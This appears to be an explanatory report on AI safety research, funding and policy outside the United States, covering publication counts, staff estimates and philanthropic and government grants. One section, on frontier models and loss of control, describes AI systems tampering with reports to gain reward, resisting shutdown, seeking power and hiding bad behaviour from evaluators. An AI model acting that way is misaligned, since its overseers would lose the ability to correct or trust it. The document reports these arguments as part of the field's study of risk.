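# AI safety research, funding and policy outside the United States

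## What is meant by AI safety, and where did the field start?

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) through research, public policy and training people to work in both. The field took shape between 2000 and the early 2020s in a few organisations, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. Universities, charities and governments in many other countries have since taken up parts of it, and they have not always used the term to mean the same thing.

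### Two senses of the term

In the narrow sense, AI safety is work on severe harm from highly capable AI, such as loss of human control or help with mass-casualty weapons. One example is testing whether a chatbot will give usable instructions for making a chemical weapon. In the broad sense, AI safety is any work on making AI systems reliable, secure, fair or harmless, including work on harms from systems already in use. A study of whether recruitment software marks down applications from women counts as AI safety only in the broad sense.

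In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini found both senses in use, sometimes within a single text. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, described the field as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then added that it is particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to the survival or long-term future of humanity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad sense. A field's boundaries affect which projects win funding and which experts governments listen to, so leaving out bias or privacy does practical harm. They answer the objection that such a broad definition covers everything by arguing that plenty of work on AI and values has little to do with reducing harm, such as work on whether an authority that uses AI has legitimate power. The broad sense is therefore not trivial, but the field it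 describes is still very large and hard to measure because its boundaries are unclear.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the narrow sense of AI safety from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned their worries into five technical problems. These include reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. But the 2016 paper was about harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of real-world systems, which is close to the broad sense. AI ethics developed alongside AI safety as a separate field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both to the mid-2010s and names two conferences where ethics researchers gathered,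 FAccT and AIES.

Which countries look active in AI safety depends heavily on which definition is used. Researchers at Georgetown University in Washington count articles under a broad definition, as Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* lists their counts for 2019 to 2024: 11,829 articles for the United States, 6,772 for China, 2,588 for Germany, 2,471 for the United Kingdom and 2,327 for India.

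The ranking would be very different on a narrow count. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, two institutes, one in Oxford and one in California, did almost all the work in 2014. Germany, China and India did not appear. This compares spending in 2014 with articles published up to 2024, but that difference cannot explain such a wide gap. The United States accounts for 21% of the Georgetown count, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) puts the number of people working on existential threats from AI at "only hundreds". A few hundred people could not have written 56,000 articles in six years, so most of the articles in the broad count must be by people working on other problems.

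Language is a further complication. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* notes that the count includes only articles with English titles or abstracts. The Chinese term usually translated as "safety", *anquan*, also means "security".

### Frontier models, loss of control and evaluation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. That level rises every few months, and so far the cost of reaching it has risen too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* put the requirements for training one in 2025 at more than 100,000 graphics processors (the chips that do the calculations) and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Less than a decade earlier, a few such chips were enough to train a language model. Very few organisations can now afford to train a frontier model, and most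 researchers, inside and outside the United States, study models that somebody else built.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Burden and colleagues set out an argument that this could happen, based on how developers train AI. Developers reward a system for a measurable proxy for what they want, such as a fall in reported crime when the aim is a fall in crime. A weak system does best by doing roughly what its developers intended, but a sufficiently capable one could score higher by tampering with the reports, and higher still by preventing anyone from interfering. Staying switched on and acquiring resources would help it with almost any goal, so the argument does not depend on the system having hostile aims.

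An off switch does not obviously make an AI system safe. If the designers give shutdown a low value, the system has an incentive to resist it, and if they give it a high value, the system has an incentive to cause it. Even if shutting down and continuing to run had exactly equal value, the system would have an incentive to gamble, forcing its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

In some versions of the argument, a single system quickly becomes far more capable than people and seizes power. In others, many systems gradually take over running companies and public services, and people lose influence little by little. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has objected to a step that both versions share. Even if most possible designs for an AI system would lead it to seek power, engineers do not pick designs at random, just as they do not build aeroplanes to fly with open windows,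 though most conceivable aeroplanes have at least one open. Burden and colleagues accept the point and think the evidence is unclear. If AI improves gradually, developers may notice bad behaviour in weaker systems and correct it, unless the systems become good at hiding it first. Much of the disagreement about loss of control is about how much warning people expect to get.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. In red-teaming, testers pose as malicious users and try to elicit dangerous answers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report a common doubt about all such tests, that good behaviour under observation may not be enough to guarantee safety, especially if the model is capable of deception. Some researchers therefore try to examine a model's internal workings directly. Evaluations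 require access to a model and people who know what to test, but not 100,000 chips, so they are probably the part of AI safety, in the narrow sense, that a country without a frontier developer can take up most easily.

The largest AI developers publish safety policies that list the dangers they will test for. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that these policies, which emphasize catastrophe, influence which evaluations researchers build and therefore which research can get funded and published. If that is right, the policies put a researcher in Nairobi or Jakarta who wants to work on a different harm at a disadvantage.

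### The founding groups

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. It first aimed to build a safe superintelligence and turned to the dangers of one only later. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its researchers (Sandberg, 2024), the institute for some years had three salaried researchers besides its director and worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a major subject there only around 2010, after a chapter that Bostrom was writing for a book on existential risk outgrew the book. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller that brought the subject to a wide public.

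The Oxford and Californian groups were in contact early on. In November 2006 the Oxford institute helped to start a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*. LessWrong, the web forum where many AI safety researchers still publish, grew out of that blog. Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. Demis Hassabis spoke at its first conference on AI, in January 2011. His London company, DeepMind, was newly founded and aimed to build general AI. Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind had large computers, paid commercial salaries and let some of its staff work on safety, and neither Oxford nor Cambridge had an employer like it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was established at Cambridge in 2012, and its first executive director came from the administration of the Oxford institute. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had given the keynote at an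 Oxford conference three years earlier, founded a centre for safe AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

The groups also eventually came to share donors. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, as key funders of the early field. But Sandberg reports that between 2005 and 2016, the Oxford institute got 60% of its money from an Oxford research school endowed by the author James Martin, 20% from a reinsurance company and 20% from private donors. American philanthropy became decisive only after that. Open Philanthropy, the San Francisco funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

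Funding for the whole field had been tiny. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that the Oxford institute and MIRI together spent $1.75 million in 2014. Spending across the field rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. By then, more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety.

Much of the new money went into field-building, meaning courses, fellowships, offices and grants intended to bring people into a research field. Sandberg describes the work more broadly, as starting with persuading other researchers that a topic deserves study and showing that progress is possible, then writing research agendas, founding organisations and steering money towards them. The Oxford institute did all of this. It started a governance programme in 2017, which left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, and it ran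 fellowships and doctoral scholarships. Field-building has since become a large activity in its own right. One team at Coefficient Giving gave over $150 million for it in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*.

By 2022 the field had far more money than when it began, but some of it was unreliable. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the large sums that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed that year, and the end of his fund when his exchange went bankrupt. The field's organisations mostly carried on. Within a year newspapers were regularly discussing existential risk from AI, and policymakers in America and Europe were asking this small community for advice. In November 2023 the British government brought other governments and the leading AI companies together for a summit at Bletchley Park.

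### Why they stayed close together

Universities are part of the explanation. Sandberg observes that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a place in an existing discipline, and AI safety at first had none of these. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had regarded the community as "very fringe". That left a small group of private donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to wherever it does the most good. Researchers who wanted grants had good reason to live where those donors and their advisers could get to know their work.

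The companies also attracted people because they had the most capable models and paid far more than a doctoral stipend. Krueger said that many researchers believe they must work in industry to study the best systems, although Transformer reported that some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

Personal trust also mattered. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, explained that an applicant he already knew was much less trouble than a stranger he would have to vet. Saving that time matters a lot in a field where many people expect dramatic change within a few years. The same hurry led researchers to publish on web forums instead of in journals.

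Anyone with an internet connection can read the forums, which must have dispersed the field to some degree. But membership of the more selective one, the AI Alignment Forum, depends on the trust of existing members, and its moderators do not consider a job in the field sufficient. The same people also appear across institutions. AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, links Bostrom to seven organisations on both sides of the Atlantic and the American researcher Paul Christiano to ten.

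Outside observers interpret this differently. Ahmed and colleagues treat the field as a single community with common values and methods, which it maintains through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Studying People to Study AI* reports the charge that the field's ties to effective altruism and related movements have made it ideologically uniform and shut out other voices. *Whose Safety?* goes further and, following the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, connects the field's intellectual roots to eugenics. A more ordinary explanation is that any young field with few members and even fewer funders is likely to be close-knit. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, criticises the insularity but finds the tight network unsurprising in a group that worked almost alone for nearly a decade.

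These explanations lead to different expectations about other countries. If money, access to models and personal trust held the field together, grants and offices elsewhere should spread it more or less intact. If shared beliefs held it together, people elsewhere may well accept the grants and then work on something else. Most of the evidence from the founding years is testimony from insiders, which cannot establish which explanation is right.

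### Research, money and policy

It helps to consider AI safety research, its funding and public policy separately, because a country can have one without the others. Research here includes the people who do it, and public policy means laws and official bodies such as AI safety institutes.

Oxford had AI safety researchers from 2005 and American grants from the mid-2010s, but the British government did not set up a body to study frontier models until 2023. Institutions can also be unable to use the money they receive. Sandberg recounts that Oxford's philosophy faculty had too little administrative capacity to hire people quickly and froze hiring at his institute from 2020, so a large part of a £13.3 million grant went unspent. He is not a neutral source, since he lost his institute in the dispute (it closed in April 2024). The unspent grant is still significant because Oxford is one of the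 richest universities in Europe.

Policy can spread with even less local support, since a parliament can adapt a foreign law in a country where nobody has ever run an evaluation and no donor has made a grant. In what is called the Brussels effect, firms or legislatures outside the European Union adopt its rules. Firms may find it cheaper to build one product to the EU standard than a separate version for each market, and legislatures may find it easier to adapt an existing law than to write a new one.

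## How much AI safety research is done outside the United States?

Most AI safety research in the broad sense probably has no American author. In the most extensive count by country, only about a fifth of articles have one. The true share must be higher, because many articles have no recorded country, but it is unlikely to reach half. No reliable count by country exists for research in the narrow sense. The closest substitutes are a count of conference papers and an estimate of staff, neither of which is broken down by country.

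### The broad count

The table below adds growth rates and citations to the Emerging Technology Observatory's totals for 2019 to 2024. The observatory counts an article as highly cited if it is among the most cited 10% of that year's articles. The last column shows the share of each country's articles that are highly cited.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share of own articles |
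|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 | 19% |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 99 or fewer | 9% or less |
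| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 100 | 10% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 99 or fewer | 11% or less |

American authors appear on 30% of the highly cited articles and Chinese authors on 16%. China has about 57% as many articles as the United States (6,772 against 11,829) and about 56% as many highly cited ones (916 against 1,643), so Chinese articles are about as likely as American ones to be highly cited. Chinese articles average fewer citations, 35.5 against 48.1, but most of that gap comes from the highly cited articles. Without those, the averages are about 14 for China and 18 for the United States.

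India's growth rate is so high because it started with very few articles. If its output grew at a steady yearly rate, it rose from about 65 articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024. The same assumption gives Germany about 640 and the United Kingdom about 590 in 2024, so India may already have been third that year. Few Indian articles are highly cited. Their recency doesn't explain this, because the observatory picks the most-cited 10% separately for each year.

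Europe looks small in the table only because the table lists its countries separately. The four largest have 7,265 articles in total, more than China, although articles with authors in two of these countries are counted twice. An older count that used a different method also put Europe near the top. *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* reported that at least one European country was among the three most productive countries in 13 of 18 groups of related papers on "trustworthy AI".

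Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has the most articles, 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Tsinghua has the largest number of highly cited articles, 145. Of the ten organisations with the most articles, only the Technical University of Munich is outside the United States and China. No British university is among the ten, although Oxford and Cambridge did a great deal to found the field.

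### What the count includes

The Emerging Technology Observatory defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are supposed to do in real use, with few harmful side effects. This includes research on robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs differ from its training data), explainability, bias and alignment with human intentions. It excludes research agendas, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, and most research on privacy and public policy. A paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI on how to regulate frontier models would probably not count, so the ranking understates the work of countries whose main strength is policy.

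The results are far from the concerns of the founding groups. In *The state of global AI safety research*, the observatory listed gender bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from, among the notable topics in an earlier edition of the data. In the latest edition, the German engineering company Bosch has 93 articles, more than the chipmaker Nvidia.

The Emerging Technology Observatory uses a statistical model to identify AI safety articles because there are tens of thousands of articles to sort, too many to read. According to its *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as AI safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of these, and the two sets of judgements agreed 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly based on keywords and dates, applied them to the marked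 articles and 15,000 others, and trained the model on the resulting labels. In testing, 73% of the articles the model picked out were ones that readers had marked as AI safety, and the model found 80% of all the articles readers had marked that way.

Those two kinds of error roughly cancel out in the total. The model's count of about 56,000 articles would correspond to about 51,000 by the readers' judgment (56,000 × 0.731 / 0.798). The errors may not cancel out for each country, though. If researchers in one country favour topics that the model often misclassifies, that country's total could be much too high or too low, and there are no published error rates by country to check this against.

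The restriction to English titles and abstracts causes a more predictable error, which is to undercount work published in other languages. The Emerging Technology Observatory says Chinese policies make it difficult to get Chinese-language publication data, so China's count of 6,772 is a minimum. Japan may be undercounted too, since Japanese is the second most common title language in the underlying collection, after English.

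### Articles without a country

Some articles have no information about where their authors work. The observatory includes them in the world total but cannot assign them to a country, so every country's share comes out too low. If a fraction *u* of all articles lacks this information, a country with a share *s* of all articles has a share *s*/(1 − *u*) of the articles that can be assigned. If *u* is 0.2, the American share rises from 21% to 26% and the Chinese share from 12% to 15%. If *u* is 0.4, the shares rise to 35% and 20%. The ratio between the two countries' shares stays the same.

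The observatory does not publish *u* for AI safety. In its whole collection of more than 280 million articles on all subjects, 21% have no author data, and some data on organisations is also missing. For AI safety, the ten totals in the country table add up to 31,796, so more than two-fifths of the articles have either no recorded country or authors only from countries outside the top ten. It would take about 26 more countries with as many articles as Japan to account for all of these, so it is much more likely that a large share of them have no recorded country.

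The American share would reach half only if *u* were about 0.58. Fewer than 24,000 articles would then have a country, but the top ten countries together have nearly 32,000 entries, so a great many articles would need to have authors in several countries.

All of this assumes that American articles are as likely as others to lack the information. If the gaps are mostly in Chinese articles, China is closer to the United States than it appears in the table. But for China to match the United States, Chinese researchers would need to have written about 5,000 more of the unassigned articles than Americans did. That is nearly a third of the unassigned articles if *u* is 0.3, and bad record-keeping alone seems unlikely to produce so large a difference.

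Future editions could have better or worse data on where authors work. One of the observatory's sources is OpenAlex, an open database of research papers. Najko's *Decrease in affiliation metadata* found that OpenAlex's new version had authors' workplaces for only about 6% of the 2025 articles from Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers. But infoDOCKET (2026) reported that a project had used a small language model to extract authors' workplaces from every paper on arXiv, where AI researchers commonly post their work before publication. That could fill many of the gaps.

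### Has the American share fallen?

The observatory has published three editions of its count, each covering six years. Read in order, they suggest that American dominance is collapsing.

| Years covered | All articles | American share | Chinese share | American share of highly cited | Chinese share of highly cited | American articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% | about 12,000 |
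| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% | about 13,500 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% | 11,829 |

The last column is a reason for doubt. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so dropping 2018 and adding 2024 should have raised the American total, but it fell by about 1,700.

The observatory changed its method between the two counts. According to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, it rebuilt its data on where authors work, which lowered some totals. It also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications. A 7% loss would remove only about 950 of the 13,500 American articles, so corrections to authors' workplaces probably account for much of the rest of the drop. The 44% and 30% shares of highly cited articles come from different datasets, so the difference between them is not evidence of a decline.

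The change between the first two editions is less clear. The American share of highly cited articles fell by 14 points, but China's share also fell, by two points, and Europe's rose by only two. Either smaller countries' share rose by an extraordinary amount in a single year, or more of the articles weren't assigned to a country. The Emerging Technology Observatory cautioned that a small American drop relative to Europe might not be meaningful, because its numbers are rough estimates.

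The United States' lead over China has still narrowed. The best evidence is the growth rates in the observatory's latest edition, because it uses the same method for every year. Chinese output grew by 365% and American output by 66%. If both grew steadily, Chinese output rose from about 30% of American output in 2019 to about 85% in 2024. The 2024 figure is less certain because data for recent years are often incomplete.

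### Joint papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory credits an article to every country where at least one of its authors works. A paper by four researchers in the United States, one in China and one in France therefore adds one article to each country's total. Fractional counting would instead give the United States four-sixths of the paper and China and France one-sixth each.

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) used fractional counting to measure countries' shares of all AI research. China produced nearly 36% of the world's output in 2025, and the United States and the European Union together produced less than 25%. China's share of AI safety articles is much lower, at 12%, but the two figures are hard to compare because Hung's shares add up to 100%, whereas the observatory's are shares of a total that includes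 articles not assigned to any country.

A safer comparison is with other subjects in the observatory's own data, for which *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives figures covering the same six years. In research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, 19% of articles had Chinese authors and 18% had American authors. For AI in medicine, the figures were 15% and 21%. China's share of articles is therefore lower in AI safety than in either of these subjects, though not very far below its share in medicine.

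Giving each country full credit for joint papers favors small countries that work with large ones. For example, a highly cited American paper whose tenth author is Australian also counts as one highly cited Australian article. This may partly explain why 19% of Australian articles are highly cited. Singapore has 165 highly cited articles but too few articles in total to make the top ten, so more than 17% of its articles must be highly cited.

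A separate dataset counts joint papers for each pair of countries and treats AI safety as its own field. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, it omits any year in which a pair has fewer than 25 joint papers, because errors in the underlying data would make such small numbers unreliable. Two countries could publish 24 joint papers a year for six years without any of them appearing in the dataset. It is useful for large countries but probably misses most of the links between, say, African universities and their partners abroad.

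Across all AI research, the United States and China collaborated with each other far more often in 2021 than either did with any other country. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that their joint output rose by about 3% that year. These figures are old, and they do not show how much of the joint work was on safety.

### Conference papers

In 2026 researchers used a language model to sort the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They classed 2,328 papers as AI safety, with separate categories for fairness and for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. This definition is narrower than Georgetown's but wider than AI safety in the narrow sense. The largest group, 657 papers, is on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Only 55 are on testing for dangerous capabilities and three on biological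 risks.

The three conferences accepted 585 safety papers between 2019 and 2024, about 1% of the Georgetown total for the same years. Most of the difference comes from counting only three conferences, since safety made up roughly 2% of their accepted papers, similar to the Emerging Technology Observatory's estimate of about 2% for AI research in general from 2018 to 2023.

Safety papers rose from 0.3% of papers at the conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not yet counting NeurIPS. Most of the new authors have no visible tie to safety organisations or funders. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that the researchers could retrieve in full, only 150 (16%) had a link to an organisation or funder on their list, compared with five of nine in 2019. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations, which is too few to change the result. The 804 papers without a link could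 have come from universities anywhere, so a survey of well-known safety organisations would miss most of the people now publishing on AI safety at these conferences.

The count leaves out workshop papers, unpublished manuscripts and forum posts, where much AI safety research appears. It also does not record countries, though a breakdown would be feasible because the papers list their authors' workplaces and the data are public. The organisations that led the most papers are only a rough guide to where the research is done. MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley, led 48 papers, the Mila institute in Montreal 46 and Google DeepMind 42. Mila's total is probably too high, because it includes some papers that its members only co-wrote or supervised.

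### Staff

A 2025 estimate put the full-time staff of dedicated AI safety organisations at about 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and about 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The estimate was based on two lists of organisations, compiled with the help of an AI search tool, and on guesses at staff numbers from the organisations' websites.

The lists name each organisation, so the people counted can be roughly divided by country. Three British bodies account for 140 people: the government's AI Security Institute (75), the Centre for the Governance of AI (40) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge (25). Five Chinese entries add up to 45 people, or about 4% of the total. China is far behind the United Kingdom on this count, although it publishes nearly three times as many AI safety articles on the Georgetown count. Neither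 list appears to include any organisation based in Africa, Latin America or India.

People who knew the organisations soon found mistakes in the list. A member of the Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of highly capable AI. A researcher at the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell founded put its technical staff at about 18, not the ten listed, and pointed out that several Chinese groups were missing. He also objected that many academics work on AI safety without belonging to an AI safety organisation. Leaving them out probably distorts comparisons between countries the most, because a country where universities do most of the research will seem to have almost nobody in the field.

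The list gives the China AI Safety and Development Association ten full-time workers, but *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes it as a network of experts and institutions with no staff and almost no budget. Without those ten workers, the Chinese total would be 35.

That description comes from a contractor who spent several weeks in spring 2026 compiling a fuller count for MATS, covering the staff and annual spending of every AI safety organisation that could be found. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later that year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* also explains why even a careful count will be rough. One investor was listed in a senior position at four organisations, apparently because he had funded them. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, devotes an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort to AI and the rest to subjects such as climate change and global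 health. Contractors are hard to include, and the count omitted the contractor who compiled it. A breakdown by country would also have to account for organisations whose staff work remotely from several countries.

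## Who pays for AI safety work, and how much of the money crosses borders?

Private donors pay for much of the work on AI safety in the narrow sense, and most of their money goes through Coefficient Giving in San Francisco. Governments probably pay for more of the research in the broad sense, but largely through general science budgets that may not mention safety. Some of the donors' money leaves the United States, but how much is unclear because nobody seems to have published a breakdown of grants by recipient country.

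### Philanthropy

Manifund, a website where people publicly raise money for AI safety projects, lists the main donors in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for applicants. The table gives the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, with shares calculated from them.

| Funder | 2025 ($M) | Share | Expected 2026 ($M) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
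| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 1% |
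| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 1% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1% | 8 | under 1% |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | under 1% | 4 | under 1% |
| **Total** | **566** | | **1,852** | |

The 2025 total is more than 80 times the field's estimated spending in 2016.

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with an index, calculated by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares. The same index works for funders. If *n* funders all gave the same amount, each would have a share of 1/*n*, and the index would be *n* × (1/*n*)² = 1/*n*. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

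For 2025, Coefficient Giving adds 0.72² = 0.52 to the index, Longview adds 0.11² = 0.01, and the other funders together add less than 0.01. The total is 0.54, equivalent to about 1.8 equal funders. For 2026, the index is 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders. The index falls because, although Coefficient Giving expects to more than double its giving, the other funders expect to give more than five times as much as they did in 2025 ($852 million against $157 million).

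Coefficient Giving's entry affects this calculation most. It is too high in that the 2025 figure includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and the $1 billion for 2026 also covers catastrophic risks as a whole. But it is also too low, because the public grants database behind the 2025 figure is incomplete. For 2026, the database omits a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, which is slightly more than all the other listed funders gave in 2025. If one counts only the $324 million from Coefficient Giving's AI fund in 2025 and assumes that AI gets the same proportion of its money in 2026, the index still falls, from 0.48 in 2025 to 0.28 in 2026, though its exact level is uncertain.

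That fall depends on several funders carrying out their plans. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biological and cyber defence. By November it had not published a list of them. If it gives only $130 million this year, the 2026 index is 0.36. Longview, which mainly advises large donors, has taken down the page that set out its $200 million target. Manifund also notes that the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. That money seems never to have arrived.

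The index also treats funders as independent, although some share donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. In 2026 Moskovitz also funded $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, alongside the fund's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons. Counting Moskovitz's contributions to these two funds as Coefficient Giving's would raise its share by only about two percentage points. But an applicant whom Moskovitz and Tallinn both distrust has fewer potential funders than the number listed in the table suggests.

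The table counts some money twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own. Manifund does not expect this to matter much overall. The table also leaves out spending by companies and governments, which matters more. For example, it excludes what Google DeepMind pays its own safety researchers.

### Where the grants go

Three of the listed funders are European. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, Astralis has British and Swedish branches, and the GTR fund belongs to a Berlin foundation that the technology investor Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa set up in 2023. The three funders expect to give about $210 million in 2026, or 11% of the total. The amount of European money for AI safety is probably lower, because Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare and other causes, and Astralis pools gifts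 from more than a dozen donors in several countries.

It is hard to work out which countries AI safety money goes to. Manifund runs Trace, a database of about $3.5 billion in AI safety funding, with more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Users can search it by funder, recipient and cause. Someone could add each recipient's country, but the result would lean towards the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain, because Trace's listed sources include American tax filings and only one government body, Britain's AI Security Institute. For funders that do not report their donations, Trace contains guesses. Its estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's total giving is $47 million, for example, but only 9% of that is itemised.

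In January 2025 Coefficient Giving, under its old name, recommended a grant of £845,790 (about $1.04 million) for ARENA, a London programme that trains engineers for alignment research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. That is more than Coefficient Giving's total spending on building up the field in Latin America, a region of over 600 million people, which is roughly estimated at $800,000, spread over a handful of grants and several years.

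A national breakdown would also have to classify grants that are hard to assign to one country. BlueDot Impact won a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026, so for about a year the grant was American money spent abroad. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 over two years for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. The benefit of those meetings is international regardless of where the organisers hold the money.

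Astralis and GTR are probably better than the larger funders at reaching people outside the English-speaking centres, since they were set up partly to do that. Astralis focuses on Europe and Asia, including China, and its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. It says it takes no money from governments or major AI companies. GTR has no geographic restriction, but the grantees it names include two in Germany, Safe AI Germany and the KIRA Center. Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, or roughly €7–17 million a year.

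How funders find projects may matter as much as where they are based. Most do not take general applications. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic does not reply to most proposals. The six funders that do take general applications (the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) expect to give $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. This share slightly understates how open the field is, because Coefficient Giving has open calls for training programmes and events, and one of its teams considers other proposals. Still, a researcher in Lagos whom no grantmaker has met can apply directly for only a small part of the money.

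Funders have a practical reason to rely on personal trust. The organisations in the table have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff on AI safety, so each staff member has to give out an average of about $13 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving's public grants for 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. A $50,000 request from an unfamiliar group can take as long to assess as a much larger one from a group the grantmaker knows, and perhaps longer if the grantmaker doesn't know the country. The field has relied on personal trust since its early days, and the arrival of large sums of money may have strengthened that reliance.

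Some funders restrict applicants by country. The data company Mercor is giving $5 million for safety research, but only to people based in the United States or Britain. The Foresight Institute strongly prefers applicants who will work from its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, although it has added a community site in Cape Town. The leading AI developers' AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million, has been somewhat more open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Toronto among the winners of a round with more than 100 proposals. The fund now appears to be winding down.

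Small grants are the easiest kind to spread across many countries, but their supply has been erratic. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund, used to make between 100 and 200 grants a year, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. It made 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026, when the Transformative AI Fund replaced it. BlueDot has made up for much of the drop in the number of grants, with 1,181 "rapid grants" by November 2026. These average only about $3,000, which could pay for a student's computing or a trip to a conference but wouldn't cover a salary for long, even in a cheap city.

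### Public money

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, leads the Alignment Project, a government programme that pays for alignment research in other countries. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* described it as a £15 million global fund when it opened in 2025. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced that by February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund averages about £450,000 per project. It is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, but few other private funders could match it.

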